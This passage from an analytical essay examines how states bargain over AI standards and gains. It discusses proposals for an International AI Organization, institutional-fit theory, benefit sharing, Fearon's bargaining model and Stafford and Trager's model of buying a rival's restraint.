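The United States and China can also make their technology more attractive to other countries. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to applications, with the worldwide adoption of American standards as one of the aims. Three days later, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered to share Chinese products and experience, especially with developing countries. A country that trains its engineers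 on one supplier's equipment will later have a reason to favour compatible standards, even if nobody asks it to.

Promises should work better here than in the format game, where B had to give up a format it preferred. A country with no AI industry may not mind which standard it uses, so a small inducement can persuade it to adopt one. But if both powers court it, each may have to raise its offer, and the country then gets more of the gain.

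Trager and colleagues proposed a much stronger form of issue linkage. States would create an International AI Organization to certify whether countries, rather than individual companies, met agreed standards for regulating AI. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Similarly, in aviation, the United States can bar the airlines of a country that does not meet international safety standards.

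This could change the result of the test for a limit on dangerous capabilities. A state that defects alone in the prisoner's dilemma gains 1 point. If it loses more than that when the other state closes its market, mutual cooperation becomes a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because neither state enforces the ban when both defect, and a state that cooperates alone still gets 0 instead of 1. The scheme therefore needs a group of participants whose combined market is too valuable to lose. It also needs good monitoring, since a ban cannot deter undetected breaches.

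Trager and colleagues address the first difficulty by suggesting that a small group could begin and admit others later. Such a group would have something like the go-it-alone power that Gruber described. They are also open to requiring each country to write the trade restrictions into its own law to be certified, so that enforcement happens by default. They concede that this stricter version could break down if a few key markets left.

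The participants would still have to decide who writes the standards. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, partly because those countries might otherwise refuse to join. They also note that consensus decision-making tends to favour powerful states. The bargaining that Krasner described would therefore continue inside the organisation. By late 2026, governments had not created such an organisation.

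### Institutional fit as a rival explanation

Mattli and Büthe accept that international standard-setting resembles the format game and that some countries do better than others, but they disagree with Krasner about why. They argue that the advantage goes to companies whose national institutions fit well with the international ones, and that this fit is largely a historical accident.

Most European countries have a single national standards body with a hierarchy much like that of ISO or IEC. It passes information down to companies and combines their views into one national position. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations, which treat information about international proposals as a benefit for their own members. American companies therefore tend to hear about proposals later and find it harder to agree on a common position. The delay matters because ISO settles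 the scope of a standard early and seldom reopens a stage it has completed.

The two political scientists tested the idea by surveying companies in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain in 2001 and 2002. They received 1,385 responses from five industries, a response rate of 32%. Among European respondents, 93% thought standards should develop first and foremost at the international level, compared with 52% of Americans. By the public enquiry stage, the last chance to influence the technical content, 83% of European companies typically knew about a forthcoming standard, compared with under 70% of American ones. European companies were also about 7 percentage points more likely than otherwise identical American companies to be "often" involved.

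Büthe and Mattli argue that national power can't explain these differences, since the United States and Europe had roughly equal economic and political resources. American companies also didn't turn to their government to make up for weak institutions, and only 0.2% said they often asked the Commerce Department to act for them. But the survey covered industries such as chemicals and steel, where the leading companies needed international standards more than AI developers do now. It also relied on companies' accounts of their experience, which only indirectly measure how much they gained or lost.

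Some of the evidence from AI supports their account. American companies lead the industry, yet OpenAI has stayed at a distance from formal standards bodies because it lacks experience with them. The large companies with influence in SC 42 get it partly through national committees. Canayaz and Wang also link gains to the secretariats that countries hold, and they found that British and French companies benefited as well as American ones. Krasner could reply that rich countries hold most of the secretariats. Büthe and Mattli also found that a company's size made no difference to its involvement once they accounted for other factors, which fits poorly with what Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said about large technology companies.

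The institutional-fit explanation works best for decisions made inside ISO and IEC. It explains less about the European Union's influence, which comes from access to its market, and it does not settle why companies take some questions to ISO and others to newer organisations. Mattli and Büthe acknowledged that a theory of power might predict rival institutions wherever existing ones failed to accommodate the strongest actors. The growth of industry groups outside ISO is consistent with that prediction, but companies created many of these groups, and Krasner's theory is about the power of states.

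## Who captures the benefits of AI

Standards affect which companies profit from AI, but governments also bargain over its gains directly. They want income from AI through profits, wages or taxes, access to AI models and the computing power that runs them, and a say in decisions such as which models companies may release and who may use them. A country can have one of these without the others. If its hospitals rent a foreign model, it has access, but it earns nothing when the owner sells the model elsewhere and can't stop the owner from withdrawing it.

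Governments can divide money in any proportion, which leaves plenty of room for compromise. Control is harder to divide because a company either releases a model or doesn't, so disputes over control look more like the choice between formats X and Y.

### How concentrated AI is

According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries had 10%. Private companies developed 91% of the notable models, so they make many of the decisions about safeguards and release.

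Some other countries are strong further up the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for the most advanced chip-making machines, and Taiwan's TSMC dominates the production of leading chips. The United States has needed the cooperation of the Dutch and Taiwanese governments to restrict chip exports to China, so both have bargaining power that isn't reflected in the number of AI models their countries produce.

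Forecasts of the gains are less certain. UN Geneva (2025) reported that UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, projected a $4.8 trillion AI market by 2033. It also reported that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were absent from discussions on governing AI. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) found that 100 companies accounted for over 40% of the world's business spending on research and development in all fields. China and the United States held about two thirds of patents in advanced technologies, which include AI.

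These figures are better evidence about access and control than about who benefits. Market size measures what customers pay, and a clinic may gain far more from a cheap diagnosis than the company that supplies it does. The location of a data centre does not show who rents it.

### How outside options divide a gain

Suppose a leading state and a follower can produce gains of 100 together, perhaps by combining the leader's models with the follower's data and customers. Without an agreement, the leader would get 40 and the follower 10, so cooperation adds 50. If they split this surplus evenly, each gets 25 more than it would without an agreement, and the leader ends up with 65 and the follower with 35.

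If the leader's outside option rises to 60, the surplus shrinks to 30 and the split becomes 75 and 25. The follower loses 10 points even though its own outside option has not changed and the total is still 100.

This illustration comes from general bargaining theory, not from Krasner, but it shows why he paid attention to credible threats to leave. Each extra point on a party's outside option adds half a point to what it gets from the agreement. This can also help the follower. If its outside option rises from 10 to 30 while the leader's stays at 40, the leader gets 55 and the follower gets 45. The even split is only an assumption, and a state that can afford to wait may get more than half the surplus.

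AI could also make some outside options worse. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) warn in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that automation could erode the advantage poorer countries have in labour-intensive industries. If this cut the follower's outside option from 10 to 0, its share of the original deal would fall from 35 to 30. It would still sign, because 30 is more than the 0 it would get otherwise. As in Gruber's account of go-it-alone power, its signature would not prove that it was better off than before.

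### Sharing benefits and sharing power

In their report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, Dennis and colleagues define benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. Some advocates want growth in poorer countries, while others want those countries to be able to develop and regulate technology for themselves. Governments that lead in AI may have geopolitical motives, such as winning allies, gaining customers or persuading other states to accept safety rules.

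The report describes three kinds of things that leaders could share:

| What is shared | Examples | What the recipient mainly gains |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for developing AI | Computing power, data, training for engineers | Access, and some independence |
| AI systems | Applications, paid connections to a company's models, open-source models | Access |
| Financial proceeds | Part of company profits or tax revenue | Income |

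None of these directly gives the recipient a say in decisions. Dennis and colleagues separately recommend that poorer countries be represented wherever governments discuss AI governance.

Benefit sharing might be unnecessary, or it might fail. Markets might spread the benefits without it. The parties' interests might conflict too much, or sharing might spread dangerous capabilities. Leading states might put their rivalry first, or use the benefits to coerce recipients. For example, a leading state could require recipients to use only its own companies' cloud services, or cut off support once they depended on it. Companies already withhold access from some places. In January 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were available in most countries, but all three excluded Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria.

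*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a later proposal from the University of Oxford, includes safety in its definition of benefit-sharing. It combines redistribution of economic gains, transfer of technology and skills, and measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. These measures limit technology transfer, so somebody has to decide which capabilities are too dangerous to share. If the leading states decide, they can use the same rule to protect both public safety and their own advantage, and other countries will find it hard to tell which aim is behind it.

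A leader that is generous with money may still refuse to share power. Benefits such as aid, medical tools or monitored use of a model leave the balance of power between the two states roughly unchanged. Sharing power includes giving the recipient things it can use against the leader's wishes, such as its own large data centres or a veto over the release of new models. In the bargaining example, an extra payment of 5 costs the leader 5 once. But if the leader provides computing power that raises the follower's outside option from 10 to 30, the leader's share falls from 65 to 55 in every later negotiation of the same kind. The distinction between benefits and power is not sharp, since a large enough payment could finance an entire AI industry.

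The follower has the opposite worry, that benefits the leader can withdraw may be too little in return for giving up its own AI programme at the leader's request. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect current efforts to reinforce the concentration of power for reasons like this. They suggest that India might be able to demand better terms because it was OpenAI's second-largest market and an important one for Google. A threat to close that market would give India leverage by lowering the companies' outside option.

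### Why a lasting agreement is harder to reach

States that agree on how to share the gains also have to keep the agreement. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argued that these problems are linked, and that almost every attempt at cooperation starts with a dispute over terms and then faces a problem of enforcement. He criticised Krasner for treating coordination and market failure as rival descriptions of world politics.

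His model has two stages. In the first, each state holds out for the version of the agreement it prefers, and both are worse off until one gives in. In the second, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each could gain briefly by cheating. If the states care a lot about the future, cooperation in the second stage is easier to sustain because a cheat has more to lose. But agreement in the first stage is harder to reach, because the benefits of better terms will last longer and a delay matters less by comparison.

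Suppose the total gain from cooperation is 1 per year, and the better terms are worth *d* more per year to each state than the worse ones. Lacking an agreement costs the states *c*₁ and *c*₂ per year, and both discount the future at a rate *r*. If neither gives in immediately, the average delay is:

*d* / [*r*(1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − *d*)]

In one of Fearon's examples, *d* is 1, each state's cost is 5 and the discount rate is 10%, which gives an average delay of one year. If the discount rate were 2%, the average delay would be five years. These delays depend on the states having only two possible agreements. If they can offer compromises and know each other's costs, they may settle at once, but uncertainty about those costs can still cause delay.

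Fearon offered the early Cold War as preliminary evidence. In the 1950s, the superpowers had no good way to check compliance, and their arms talks were mostly not serious. Satellite reconnaissance made checking easier in the 1960s. The main obstacle to the agreement that followed was disagreement over which missiles to count and how many each side could keep.

Fearon's argument, applied to AI, suggests that governments will fight hardest over terms they expect to last. A treaty that fixed voting rights in a new AI organisation might bind them for decades, as the ITU's voting rule did. A limit on computing power might be obsolete in three years, so they would have less reason to hold out over the exact number. An expiry date would lower the stakes of any agreement, but a state would also have less to lose by cheating. Governments could make the basic commitment permanent and renegotiate the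 numbers on a schedule, though each renegotiation would give the stronger side another chance to press its advantage.

Fearon's model supports Krasner on who wins. When states are unsure of each other's costs, the one that loses less from having no agreement holds out longer and gets its preferred terms. But Fearon also found that lopsided agreements are harder to enforce between equally powerful states, because the state with the worse share is more tempted to break them. A leading state that wants a durable agreement with a strong rival therefore has some reason to take less than it could get.

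AI developers may need to choose compatible rules for how their systems bargain with one another. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that if developers cannot tell which rules will favour them, they have less to fight about and can concentrate on avoiding conflict. The same reasoning would favour negotiating the division of AI's gains early, before countries know who will be ahead. However, the United States and China already know that they are ahead, which removes much of the benefit.

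### Buying restraint from a rival

Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) models an agreement in which a leading state shares some technology and a lagging state stops competing for the most powerful kind. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons receive this help and promise not to acquire them.

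In the model, each state decides in every period whether to pay for AI research. Research may produce a useful discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. At some unknown point, a discovery produces "transformative AI", which gives the winner a lasting benefit and does lasting harm to the loser. Under the agreement, only the leader does research. Each time it discovers something new, it gives the other state one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the agreement, the race resumes.

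The leader benefits because it is certain to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents. Paying the laggard in cash would often work less well than sharing technology. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop once it was too far ahead for the laggard to catch up, and the laggard would foresee this. If it paid everything at the start, the laggard could take the money and continue racing. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise.

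This works only under certain conditions. When ordinary AI advances bring small benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind will give up with or without an agreement. When those benefits are larger and the prize for winning is large, the gap may need to be moderate. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both states cooperate if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it prefers to race because it might win, and if it is three or more behind, the leader prefers to race because it has little to fear.

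The race is a market failure because it can leave both states worse off than the agreement would. But the states also have a distributional conflict over the terms of the agreement. The laggard would prefer to get two old discoveries for each new one, while the leader would prefer to give one old discovery for every two new ones. More than one exchange rate might prevent a race. Stafford and Trager assume a rate of one for one, so their model does not explain how the states would settle on it.

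The agreement also lets the leader win. In the same example, the winner gains 1 point from transformative AI in every later period and the loser loses 4. The laggard accepts because it would probably lose the race anyway. The model has no further moves after that, so the laggard has no way to enforce a promise to share the gains from transformative AI itself. It would have to secure its share earlier, while it could still threaten to compete.

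The nuclear precedent is encouraging but hard to interpret. Stafford and Trager say that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have, but they acknowledge that military alliances also helped. AI may be harder than nuclear technology to separate into safe and dangerous parts. Dennis and colleagues caution that sharing the wrong technology could bring a laggard close enough to join a race it would otherwise have avoided.

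### Will the leaders keep most of the gains?

The countries leading in AI have strong alternatives to an international agreement. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that neither the United States nor China currently has a reason to accept binding international rules. The United States can regulate its companies at home. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models and training methods. Most other countries care more about getting access to AI than about regulating it.

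Governments also have far less money for the task than the companies they would regulate. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on capital projects in 2026. The European Union allocated €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act.

They think a crisis could break the deadlock, as the Chernobyl disaster did for nuclear safety rules. In the bargaining example, a crisis that made going alone more dangerous might cut the leader's outside option from 60 back to 40, and its share from 75 to 65. But a crisis could also hurt the followers more than the leader and leave them with less bargaining power. This argument is mainly about rules, and a leader that rejects every treaty can still lose income to competitors.

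Falling prices suggest that much of the value of existing AI goes to the people who use it, wherever they live. The cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped rapidly, so customers can soon use a much cheaper model for a task that once needed the most expensive one. This gives the companies that develop AI little time to charge a high price.

Open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, improve other countries' outside options more directly. The United Nations panel points out that users can keep sensitive data at home and that the developer cannot revoke their access. The best of these models come from Chinese companies and trail the strongest proprietary models by some months. A government negotiating with an American company can therefore turn down a bad offer and still have a capable model. If access to such a model raises the follower's outside option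 from 10 to 30, its share rises by 10 points whether the leader's outside option is 40 or 60.

To realise those gains, a country also needs chips and electricity to run the model, and the panel found that access produces little economic value until organisations have the skills and data to use it. Prices for older capabilities are a poor guide to the newest models, which could matter most in military competition or scientific research. Leading states may restrict those models on security grounds. The security concern is real, because users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and its developer cannot monitor how they use it.

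The leaders therefore seem more likely to keep control than to keep most of the income. Cheap and open models spread the value of AI among its users, but the companies that train new models still decide what to build and whether to publish it. A country that downloads an open-weight model has lasting control over that copy but no say over the next model.
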